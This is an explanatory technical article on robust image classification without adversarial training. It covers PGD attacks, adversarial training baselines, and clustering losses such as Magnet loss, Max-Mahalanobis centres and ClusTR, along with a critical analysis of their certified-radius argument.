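# Robust training without adversarial examples: clustering losses and how they fare under strong attacks

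## What is adversary-free robust training an alternative to?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have kept working. The developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. Adversary-free robust training aims for the same resistance using only clean images. One family of methods tries to achieve this by gathering the network's internal representations of each class into tight, well-separated clusters.

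### One image and a budget

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most an attacker may change any single number. The common choice on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, so a value of 100 on the original scale may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The attacker may change all 3,072 numbers at once, because the budget limits only the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation δ, which is the size of the largest single change.

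Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph x as a frog. An adversarial example for x is then another image that lies within ε of x, has only valid pixel values, and gets any label other than frog, by the definition used in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why changes a person can barely see, such as eight levels out of 255, can matter. A linear model scores an image by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the products. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The total therefore grows with n, even though each value changes by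 only ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and 8/255 × 3,072 is about 96, so the attack shifts the score as much as changing 96 values with average-sized weights from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

Most classifiers process an image in two stages. Many layers turn the image into a vector called the feature, and a short final step turns the feature into one score per class. The CIFAR-10 networks in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (Alfarra, Pérez et al., 2020) use a feature of 512 numbers. An attacker's changes to the image affect the scores through the feature, so some researchers try to make the feature robust.

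A white-box attack may use the network's weights and gradients. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack, and it depends heavily on the attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured one CIFAR-10 network at 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after a seven-step attack and 45.8% after a twenty-step attack. The network's true robustness, the share of images for which no adversarial example exists within the budget, is at most 45.8% and may well be lower. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and it can be a very loose one if the network's gradients mislead the attack (gradient masking).

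### The PGD attack

The multi-step attack in those measurements was projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training lowers the loss L by changing the weights θ. PGD works the other way round, holding the weights fixed and changing the image so that the loss on the true label y rises:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL holds 3,072 slopes, one for each input value, and PGD uses only their signs. If the loss were linear near the image and each value could change only up to a fixed limit, the loss would rise most if every value moved by the full limit in its uphill direction, however shallow the slope. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of full size ε in this way.

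The loss is not linear over the whole budget, so PGD takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues used α = 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Four steps can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget, and further steps let the attack change direction.

The symbol Π stands for projection, which for the ℓ∞ norm is clipping. A value that started at 100 and has reached 107 would go to 109 on the next step, and projection sets it back to 108. A second clip keeps every value in the valid range.

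The loss surface has many separate peaks, and where the climb ends depends on where it begins, so PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. A careful evaluation repeats the attack from several starting points and counts an image as correct only if the network gets it right every time. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 93.2% of images correctly against 40 steps from one start and 90.4% against the same attack with 20 restarts. They also ran 100,000 restarts on individual images and found that the peaks, though far apart, had very similar heights. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has good experimental support, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist.

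### Training on the attacked images

If PGD is close to the worst that a gradient-based attacker can do, it makes sense to train against it. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximisation, an attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the trainer then solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. A small enough inner maximum would guarantee that no allowed perturbation fools the network, but PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the guarantee does not hold in practice.

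One training step on CIFAR-10 goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels, and add random noise within the budget to each image.
2. Freeze the weights and run seven PGD steps on every image.
3. Pass the attacked images through the network, compute the loss against the true labels, and update the weights by ordinary gradient descent.
4. Discard the attacked images. When the same photographs come round again the weights will have changed, and the attack starts afresh.

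Changing the weights in step 3 also changes which perturbation is worst, so it is not obvious that this step makes progress on the min-max problem. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the inner maximum. Real networks are not smooth, and PGD does not find the exact worst case. Mądry and colleagues conceded both points and relied on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. Network size also mattered, as their smallest networks learned only to give every image the same label when trained against PGD.

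Step 2 accounts for the extra computation. Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the image, which together take about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. The PGD steps have to run one after another because each gradient depends on the image the previous step produced. An update with k PGD steps takes k + 1 forward-backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training, so seven PGD steps require roughly eight times the computation.

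Two variants of this recipe are common baselines for adversary-free methods. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed TRADES, which minimises the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for the clean and the attacked image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x'))\Big]$$

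A PGD search finds the x′ that makes the two predictions differ most, and the weight 1/λ sets how much robustness counts relative to clean accuracy.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced free adversarial training, which uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the image. The method trains on each batch several times in a row (eight in the version that Alfarra and colleagues compare against), and each repeat updates the weights and advances the attack by one step. It reduces the number of passes through the dataset by the same factor, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

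### Reasons to avoid adversarial examples

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed one of the clustering losses and gave two reasons for looking beyond adversarial training. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and it can lower accuracy on clean images. A third reason is that the result depends on the attack used in training.

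In 2017, the computation needed for adversarial training was a strong reason to look for an alternative, but that reason weakened quickly. Free adversarial training removed much of the overhead. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) then showed that training with a single FGSM step from a random starting point could match PGD training, with a CIFAR-10 run of six minutes. An adversary-free method that offers only speed now has to compete with fast adversarial training.

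Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 architecture that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ in TRADES from 0.1 to 5, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.5% to 50.6% while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

It is less clear that adversarial training causes this. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built an artificial task in which the data itself creates a conflict between accuracy and robustness. One input agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many other inputs each lean towards the label by a small amount η, and their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each input by up to 2η can reverse all of these small leanings, so a classifier that relies on the average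 fails. They proved that on this task any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ, which is 19% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy.

The theorem holds for every classifier, whatever the training method. To the extent that real images resemble this task, an adversary-free method that achieves real robustness will also lose clean accuracy. In the same work, Tsipras and colleagues obtained a robust linear classifier on MNIST by ordinary training, with no attacks, after restricting it to inputs that correlate well with the label. This is some encouragement for adversary-free methods, because it shows that the fragile evidence can be removed without an attack, at least for a simple model.

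The most serious of the three complaints is that robustness can depend on the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to handle those examples but had no robustness against PGD. Wong and colleagues' one-step training from a random start gave 85.3% clean accuracy and 44.0% under PGD. Starting the attack from the unperturbed image instead left clean accuracy at 85.2% but reduced robust accuracy to 0.00%. Doubling the step size to 16/255, again from a random start, had the same effect. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting, and it remains a research problem. *SORA* (2026), for example, includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether other methods overcome it. A method that never uses an attack in training cannot overfit to one, which is a good part of its appeal, but it may still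 fail to resist attacks.

### Where "adversary-free" begins and ends

Alfarra and colleagues describe their method, ClusTR (Clustering Training for Robustness), as "adversary-free". Adversary-free training aims at robustness without generating adversarial examples, so every weight update uses the training images unchanged apart from routine augmentation such as random cropping. Clustering losses, which pull the features of each class towards that class's centres, fit this description. The term covers only training, and testing whether the finished network is robust still requires attacking it.

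Training on random noise is also adversary-free, but it hardly helps. In experiments on MNIST with a perturbation budget ε of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Adversarial training reduced that to 17.9%, while adding a random +ε or −ε to every pixel during training only reduced it to 86.2%. The linear model explains this difference, because random changes mostly cancel when the model adds them up. With 3,072 weights of equal size, a typical random perturbation moves the score about 55 times less than a deliberate one. An adversary-free method therefore needs some other way to prepare a network for the rare directions that move the score substantially.

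Some methods get those directions from the gradient without training on attacked images, and they sit on the border. The clearest case is CURE (curvature regularisation), from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. CURE keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds the penalty

$$\|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\|^2$$

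where ℓ is the loss as a function of the image, z is the gradient-sign direction scaled to unit length, and h is a fixed distance. The penalty is small when the gradient barely changes along z, which means that the loss surface is nearly straight in the direction where an attack would start. CURE runs no search for a worst perturbation and never fits a label to a shifted image. Computing the penalty takes two backward passes, against about ten for a strong training attack. But z is the direction of an FGSM step, so CURE is adversary-free only in the sense that it trains on no attacked input.

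Local linearity regularisation, from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), is closer to adversarial training. It also adds a penalty to the clean loss, but computing that penalty requires using gradient descent to find the point within the perturbation budget where a linear approximation of the loss is least accurate. This inner optimisation is much like PGD's but takes fewer steps.

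TRADES is not adversary-free because, although it fits labels only to clean images, its penalty needs a newly attacked image at every update. Alfarra and colleagues also tested a hybrid that adds a one-step version of TRADES to ClusTR, which is not adversary-free for the same reason. The hybrid produced the highest robust accuracies in their paper, well above those of ClusTR alone.

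## How do clustering losses shape a network's features?

Clustering losses act directly on a network's features. Ordinary training also shapes the features, through a loss called softmax cross-entropy. Write z for the feature of an image and y for its true class. The final layer computes a score W_l·z + b_l for each class l, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{SCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(W_y\cdot z + b_y)}{\sum_{l}\exp(W_l\cdot z + b_l)}$$

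The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the true class. As the true class's score rises further above the others, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero.

### What cross-entropy leaves open

Adding the same number to every score leaves the fraction unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. To work out where the features end up, Pang and colleagues approximated the loss by keeping only the true class and its rival, the highest-scoring wrong class. This gives log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the true class's score minus the rival's. All features with the same gap have the same loss, and they form a flat surface (a straight line, if the feature has only two numbers). The features of two frog images can be any distance apart on that surface while both images have a very low loss. There is also no best position for a frog image's features, because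 moving them further from the rival class always lowers the loss a little more.

Pang and colleagues were concerned with sample density, the number of training features per unit of volume in feature space. Earlier theoretical work had shown that robust classification can need far more training examples than ordinary classification, and CIFAR-10 has a fixed number of images. They reasoned that if a class's features are packed into a small region, each one has many neighbours with the same label, which might partly make up for the missing data. They supported this intuition with experiments rather than a proof.

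They proved that density can fall to zero as the loss does, but for a generalised loss in which each class has its own centre and scale. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary cross-entropy because it excludes equal scales. For cross-entropy, they make the weaker point that nothing in the loss directly controls density.

You can't tell from a network's accuracy whether its features are compact. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) varied the scale of the features in a ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. The network classified well when the feature space was relatively large, but its classes were compact and well separated only when the space was smaller.

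### Adding a pull towards a centre

The simplest remedy keeps cross-entropy and adds a penalty on the distance between each feature and the centre μ_y of its class. Wen, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, introduced this as centre loss:

$$L = L_{\text{SCE}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|z-\mu_y\|_2^2$$

Researchers first developed clustering losses for face recognition, not for defending against adversarial attacks. A face recognition system has to compare photographs of people who were not in its training data, so the distances between features have to indicate whether two photographs show the same person.

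Ideally μ_y would be the average feature of the whole class, but recomputing that after every weight update would take a pass through the entire training set. Wen and colleagues instead move each centre towards the features in the current batch. If a batch contains n images of a class, the centre moves a fraction α·n/(n + 1) of the way to their average. With their setting of α = 0.5, three frog images move the frog centre 37.5% of the way. Even a small penalty, with λ = 0.003, raised accuracy at judging whether two photographs show the same person from 97.37% to 99.28% on a standard test set.

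The added term only pulls features toward their class centres. On its own it would be useless, because a network could bring it to zero by setting every feature and every centre to zero. Cross-entropy therefore has to keep the classes apart, and Pang and colleagues object that training then has to trade compactness within classes against separation between them. The softmax layer still makes the prediction when the task is to choose among known classes, but for faces, Wen and colleagues compared the features directly.

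Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, added an explicit push, this time with adversarial attacks in view. For k classes with centres μ_j, which they call prototypes, the prototype conformity loss of one image is

$$L_{\text{PC}} = \|z-\mu_y\|_2 \;-\; \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\|z-\mu_j\|_2 + \|\mu_y-\mu_j\|_2\Big)$$

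The first term pulls the feature towards its own prototype. Inside the sum, one distance pushes the feature away from the other prototypes, and the other pushes the prototypes apart. The prototypes are learned along with the network's weights. The loss has no lower limit. If every feature sits on its prototype, doubling all the distances doubles the size of the negative loss, so any limit on the distances has to come from elsewhere in training.

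Mustafa and colleagues also applied the loss at several depths. In their 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, small side branches turn the output of intermediate layers into vectors, and each vector gets its own prototypes and copy of the loss. Applying the loss only to the first group of layers cut clean accuracy from 90.8% to 74.3%, perhaps because early layers cannot yet separate the classes. With the loss at the last three positions, clean accuracy was 90.5%, and accuracy under their own PGD attack was about twice as high as with the loss at the final position alone.

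The network trains for 200 epochs (passes through the data) with cross-entropy alone, then for 300 more with both losses. The published algorithm also adds adversarial examples to the training set, and Mustafa and colleagues report results with and without that step.

At test time the network can choose the class of the nearest prototype or use its softmax layer, and the two performed about equally well. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) combines nearest-prototype classification with training that limits how much a small change in the image can change the feature. Centre loss and prototype conformity loss impose no such limit, since they act only on the features of the training images.

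### Fixing the centres in advance

If moving centres make the pull and the push compete, one way out is to settle the push before training begins. Pang and colleagues' Max-Mahalanobis centre loss places the centres once and never moves them. It also drops cross-entropy altogether, leaving only the pull:

$$L_{\text{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|z-\mu_y^*\|_2^2$$

The centres μ* all have the same length, which Pang and colleagues set to 10, and they point in directions as far apart as possible. Two centres lie at the ends of a line segment, three at the corners of an equilateral triangle and four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. For L classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centres is −1/(L − 1). With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the angle is about 96° and any two centres are about 14.9 apart.

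A short algorithm builds the class centres. The first is a unit vector along the first axis. For each later centre, the algorithm sets the coordinates one at a time so that the centre makes the required angle with every earlier one, then sets a last coordinate to bring its length to 1. Finally, it multiplies all the centres by 10. This works for up to d + 1 classes when the feature has d numbers.

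Pang and colleagues call these centres optimal in a sense taken from an earlier paper led by Pang, *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018), which assumed that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, with the same shape for every class. In that model, the classifier's robustness is roughly half the smallest distance between two class means, and this arrangement makes that distance as large as possible for means of a given length. The calculation concerns changes to the features, whereas an attacker changes the image.

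The same 2018 method trained with the fixed centres inside a softmax. The squared distance to every centre includes the squared length of the feature, which cancels out of the softmax fraction, so the loss again depends only on differences between scores. Well-placed centres therefore do not produce tight clusters by themselves. Training on the squared distance itself does, because that loss has a single minimum for each class. If a frog image has a loss of at most C, its feature must lie within √(2C) of the frog centre. Halving C shrinks the volume of that ball by a factor of 2^(d/2), where d is the number of values in the feature, or by 2^256 when d is 512.

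The network predicts the class with the nearest centre, and a softmax turns the distances into probabilities. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.7%, against 92.9% for the same architecture trained with cross-entropy. One weakness is that the scheme treats every pair of classes as equally different. Pang and colleagues thought this reasonable for CIFAR-10 but doubtful for CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes fall into twenty natural groups. They sketched a version with centres arranged in a tree and left testing it to future work.

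### Several clusters per class

All the losses so far give each class one centre. Photographs of manta rays in deep water and photographs of manta rays with people look quite different, and squeezing them into a single clump throws that difference away. Rippel, Dollar and colleagues (2015), in *Metric Learning with Adaptive Density Discrimination*, designed the Magnet loss to let a class split into K clusters, and in their experiments manta rays did separate in this way. Write μ(z) for the nearest centre of the feature's own class and μ_{c,k} for the k-th centre of class c. The loss of one image is

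$$L_{\text{Magnet}} = \Big\{\alpha + \frac{\|z-\mu(z)\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sum_{c\neq y}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\|z-\mu_{c,k}\|^2/2\sigma^2}\Big\}_+$$

σ² is the average squared distance between features and their own centres, so the loss measures every distance relative to the current spread of the clusters. The second term pulls the feature towards the nearest centre of its own class. The logarithm pushes it away from the centres of other classes, and the closest of those contribute most to the sum. The braces with a plus sign denote a hinge, which replaces negative values with zero, so an image stops contributing once its feature is close enough to its own centre relative to the others.

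How safely depends on α. The expression in braces is zero or less exactly when

$$\sum_{c\neq y}\sum_{k} e^{-\|z-\mu_{c,k}\|^2/2\sigma^2} \;\le\; e^{-\alpha}\, e^{-\|z-\mu(z)\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The wrong-class terms together must therefore be at most e^(−α) times the own-class term. Rippel and colleagues usually found α ≈ 1 best, which means the wrong-class terms can total at most about 37% of the own-class term. On CIFAR-10, Alfarra and colleagues use α = 12.5 in ClusTR, which lowers that limit to about one part in 268,000. At this α, if there is only one wrong centre, the squared distance to it must exceed the squared distance to the own centre by at least 25σ². If each of the nine wrong classes has two clusters, and all 18 centres are equally far away, the difference must be at least about 31σ².

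### One point under two losses

Consider an example with two classes, frog and truck, where each feature has two numbers. The frog centre is at (3, 0) and the truck centre is at (−3, 0), which is the Max-Mahalanobis arrangement for two classes with centres of length 3. In this example, Magnet loss uses the same two centres, with σ² = 1 and α = 12.5. A frog whose feature is (1, 2) has a squared distance of 8 to the frog centre and 20 to the truck centre. Its Max-Mahalanobis loss is 8/2 = 4, and its Magnet loss is 12.5 + 8/2 − 20/2 = 6.5.

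| Frog's feature | Squared distance to frog centre | Squared distance to truck centre | Max-Mahalanobis loss | Magnet loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 8 | 20 | 4 | 6.5 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 26 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 5) | 26 | 50 | 13 | 0.5 |

Moving the point to (2, 1) lowers both losses. The truck term is e^(−12) times the frog term, still above the required e^(−12.5), so a little Magnet loss remains. Magnet loss reaches zero when the first coordinate passes 25/12 (about 2.08), well before the point reaches its centre, whereas Max-Mahalanobis loss reaches zero only at the centre.

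In the last row of the table, the feature (2, 5) is far from the frog centre and has a Max-Mahalanobis loss of 13, but its Magnet loss is 0.5, the same as at (2, 1). Magnet loss subtracts one squared distance from the other, so the squared length of the feature cancels, as it does in a softmax. With the centres and σ² held fixed, the loss depends only on the first coordinate, and the feature can move up or down without changing the loss. Pang and colleagues' complaint about cross-entropy applies to Magnet loss too.

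Magnet loss tightens clusters through σ². If all the clusters shrink until σ² is 0.5, the loss at (1, 2) falls from 6.5 to 0.5 even if that point doesn't move. Rippel and colleagues estimate the centres and σ² from the images in the current batch and compute gradients through the whole expression, so training can lower the loss by tightening the clusters. However, this pressure acts on the average spread, and it disappears for images whose hinge loss is already zero. A stray feature on the right side of the boundary is therefore pulled in much less strongly than it would be under Max-Mahalanobis loss.

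### The ClusTR recipe

Alfarra and colleagues built ClusTR around Magnet loss, though they expect other clustering losses to work as well. On CIFAR-10 the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a ResNet18 with ordinary cross-entropy on clean images until it reaches about 90% test accuracy. This is the warm start.
2. Remove the final linear layer, so that the network's output is the 512-number feature.
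3. Compute the features of the training images and divide each class into two clusters with k-means, which alternates between assigning every feature to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its features. The k-means++ version chooses starting centres that tend to be far apart. Ten classes give 20 centres.
4. Fine-tune the network with Magnet loss, using α = 12.5 and a learning rate a hundred times smaller than the one the warm start began with. Each batch contains 20 images from each of 12 clusters, 240 in all.
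5. Recompute the clusters after every epoch, and stop after 30 epochs.

The batches in step 4 are built with Rippel and colleagues' sampling method, which picks one cluster at random, favouring those with a high loss, and adds the nearest clusters from other classes. This focuses training on the regions where classes overlap, and some images appear several times in an epoch while others don't appear at all. The clusters need refreshing because the features move as the weights change. Rippel and colleagues tried to save time by reusing features stored from earlier batches, but found that the outdated features badly distorted which clusters counted as neighbours.

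At test time ClusTR uses a soft version of the nearest-centre rule. The probability of class c is

$$p_c(z) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-\|z-\mu_{c,j}\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{v}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-\|z-\mu_{v,j}\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. Both clusters of a class count towards its total. An image that clears the hinge at α = 12.5 gets a probability of at least 99.9996% for its own class, so a well-trained ClusTR network is extremely confident on most of its training images.

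The warm start reduced training time on CIFAR-10 from 106 to 83 minutes. It also helped clean accuracy, which was 83.1% with Magnet loss from scratch and 87.3% with the full recipe, though ordinary training reached 95.0%. Rippel and colleagues also used a warm start, but a much shorter one of three epochs. They warned against starting from a fully trained classifier, because it has already discarded much of the variation within classes that Magnet loss is meant to preserve. ClusTR starts from a network much closer to fully trained. That may matter less for ClusTR, which depends more on separating classes than on preserving fine distinctions within them.

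### Do ordinary features already cluster?

Alfarra and colleagues tested whether an ordinarily trained network already has features clustered well enough to replace its last layer with a nearest-centre rule, which would make a clustering loss unnecessary. They ran k-means on the features of a ResNet18 with 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and classified with the soft rule above. Accuracy fell to 21.6%. Accuracy under attack cannot be higher than that, so they concluded that the network has to be trained to cluster its features.

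Other measurements give reason to question the 21.6% figure. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) tested an ordinary ResNet-18 with 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At different depths of the network, they computed one centre per class from the labelled training images and gave each test image the class of the nearest centre. In the last four of the network's eight blocks, this rule matched the network's own accuracy, even after they compressed the features to ten numbers or fewer.

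Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found the same tendency far more widely, in three kinds of network trained with cross-entropy on seven image datasets. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. The features of each class moved towards their average, and the final layer came to agree with the nearest-centre rule. The class averages, measured from their overall mean, also spread out until the cosine between any two approached −1/(L − 1), where L is the number of classes, which is the arrangement Pang and colleagues fix in advance.

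Pang and colleagues' argument can still be right about the loss itself. But training also involves weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) cites a proof that, in certain cases, cross-entropy combined with weight decay is minimized exactly at such a collapsed arrangement. The proof uses a simplified model that treats the features as free variables. Cross-entropy alone lets the features spread out, but the rest of the training procedure may greatly limit that spread.

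The 21.6% is therefore most likely explained by how Alfarra and colleagues built their centres. They do not make clear whether they ran k-means separately within each class, as in ClusTR, or on all the features at once. If they ran it on all the features, a cluster could easily mix several classes. Either way, Harley and colleagues showed that a nearest-centre classifier can be accurate on clean images using ordinary features, so the ablation does not establish that a network must be trained to cluster its features.

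Neural collapse gives a better argument for building clustering into training. Papyan and colleagues saw robustness improve as the collapse progressed. But if the collapse were complete, the final layer and the nearest-centre rule would agree on the label of every feature, so switching from one to the other would change no predictions on clean or attacked images. The ordinary network in Alfarra and colleagues' comparison classified none of the attacked images correctly. For such a network, switching can help only where the two rules still disagree, and any larger gain has to come from changing how the network maps images to features.

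## Why should clustered features make a network robust?

Clustering losses pull the features of clean images into tight, well-separated clusters. This helps against an attacker only if a small change to an image cannot move its feature into another class's region. Alfarra and colleagues made the most explicit argument that clustering does help. They proved that every image has a radius within which no perturbation can change a nearest-centre classifier's answer, and they argued that a clustering loss makes this radius larger. The proof is sound for two classes. But the radius also depends on how much the network stretches distances, which a clustering loss does not limit.

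### The certified radius

Write f(x) for the feature of an image x, and suppose there are two classes with one centre each, μ₁ for frogs and μ₂ for trucks. The network's Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two images:

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y$$

All lengths here are ordinary straight-line distances (the ℓ2 norm). If f(x) is closer to μ₁, the classifier answers "frog". Proposition 1 in Alfarra and colleagues' paper guarantees the same answer for the perturbed image x + δ whenever

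$$\|\delta\| < \frac{\|f(x)-\mu_2\|^2-\|f(x)-\mu_1\|^2}{2L\,\|\mu_2-\mu_1\|}$$

The proof uses the difference between the two squared distances, g(x) = ‖f(x) − μ₂‖² − ‖f(x) − μ₁‖², which is positive as long as the network's answer is "frog".

1. Suppose the perturbation moves the feature by v = f(x + δ) − f(x). If you expand the squares, most terms cancel and g(x + δ) = g(x) + 2v·(μ₁ − μ₂).
2. The gap shrinks fastest when v points from the frog centre straight towards the truck centre. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so the gap shrinks by at most 2‖v‖‖μ₂ − μ₁‖.
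3. The Lipschitz condition limits ‖v‖ to L‖δ‖. The new gap is therefore at least g(x) − 2L‖δ‖‖μ₂ − μ₁‖, which is positive exactly when δ satisfies the bound.

The points equally far from both centres form a flat boundary, a hyperplane, halfway between them. The distance from f(x) to that boundary is g(x)/(2‖μ₂ − μ₁‖). A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ moves the feature by at most L‖δ‖, so the certified radius is the distance to the boundary divided by L.

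Alfarra and colleagues call the radius tight, which is true in the sense that L and the distances alone can't guarantee a larger one, since a network that just multiplies its input by L reaches the boundary at exactly this radius. A real network may withstand much larger perturbations, because L measures the most it stretches distances anywhere, and it may stretch them less around most images. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* has a version of the theorem that needs the bound on stretching to hold only around the image in question.

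An ordinary softmax network also has a certified radius. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a more general result that Tsuzuku and colleagues published in 2018, which gives a radius by comparing the top score's lead over the runner-up with the Lipschitz constant. The argument for clustering losses therefore holds only if they make the radius larger.

For more than two classes, Alfarra and colleagues apply the formula to the two centres closest to f(x). This works if all the centres are equally far apart, as in the Max-Mahalanobis arrangement, but otherwise it can overstate the radius. Suppose L = 1 and the features are single numbers, with f(x) at 0, the centre of its own class at 1, and two wrong centres at 2 and −2.1. The two closest centres are at 1 and 2, and the boundary between them is at 1.5, so the formula gives a radius of 1.5. But the boundary between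 the centres at 1 and −2.1 is at −0.55, so moving f(x) just over 0.55 in that direction changes the predicted class.

The fix is to compute the radius against every wrong centre and keep the smallest. When each class has several clusters, this means comparing the closest centre of the predicted class with every centre of the other classes. The resulting radius applies to a classifier that picks the class of the nearest centre. It may not apply to ClusTR's soft rule, which adds up the contributions of a class's clusters and can predict a different class near a boundary.

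### How much depends on the Lipschitz constant

Suppose a frog's feature is 1 away from the frog centre and 9 away from the truck centre, and the centres are 10 apart. The radius is (81 − 1)/(2 × L × 10) = 4/L. An attacker needs a perturbation of length at least 4 if L = 1, but if L = 100 the guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than 0.04, even though the clusters are the same.

Spreading the clusters out doesn't necessarily help either. If you double every feature and every centre, the distances become 2, 18 and 20, and the feature is 8 from the boundary instead of 4. But the doubled network also stretches distances twice as much, so the radius is still 8/(2L) = 4/L.

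Compactness matters less than distance from the boundary. In the earlier example, the frog centre is at (3, 0), the truck centre is at (−3, 0), and the boundary is the vertical line through zero. Features at (2, 1) and (2, 5) both have a radius of 2/L, though their Max-Mahalanobis losses are 1 and 13. A feature at (5, 0) has a radius of 5/L, but the Max-Mahalanobis loss would pull it back to the centre, where the radius is 3/L. Tight clusters help the certificate by keeping stray features away from the boundary, but pulling features that are already far from it closer to their centre does not help.

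The larger problem is that a clustering loss depends only on the features of the training images, while L depends on what the network does between them. Suppose an image is a single number, with every training frog at 0 and every training truck at 1, and the feature centres are at −5 and 5. One network's output rises evenly from −5 to 5 as the input goes from 0 to 1, so it has L = 10 and a certified radius of 0.5. Another's stays at −5 until the input reaches 0.01, then rises evenly to 5 by 0.02. It has L = 1,000 and a certified radius of 0.005, and changing the input from 0 to 0.016 makes it classify a frog as a truck. Both networks put every training feature exactly on its centre, so any loss computed from those features and centres has the same value for both, even though the first network is safer.

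The same reasoning puts an upper limit on the certified radius. If the features sit exactly on centres a distance D apart, and some frog image lies a distance s from some truck image, the network must map two images s apart to features D apart. L is then at least D/s, so the certified radius D/(2L) is at most s/2. Even with perfect clusters, the certified radius can be no more than half the distance between the closest images of different classes, and it reaches that limit only if the network's output changes gradually enough everywhere.

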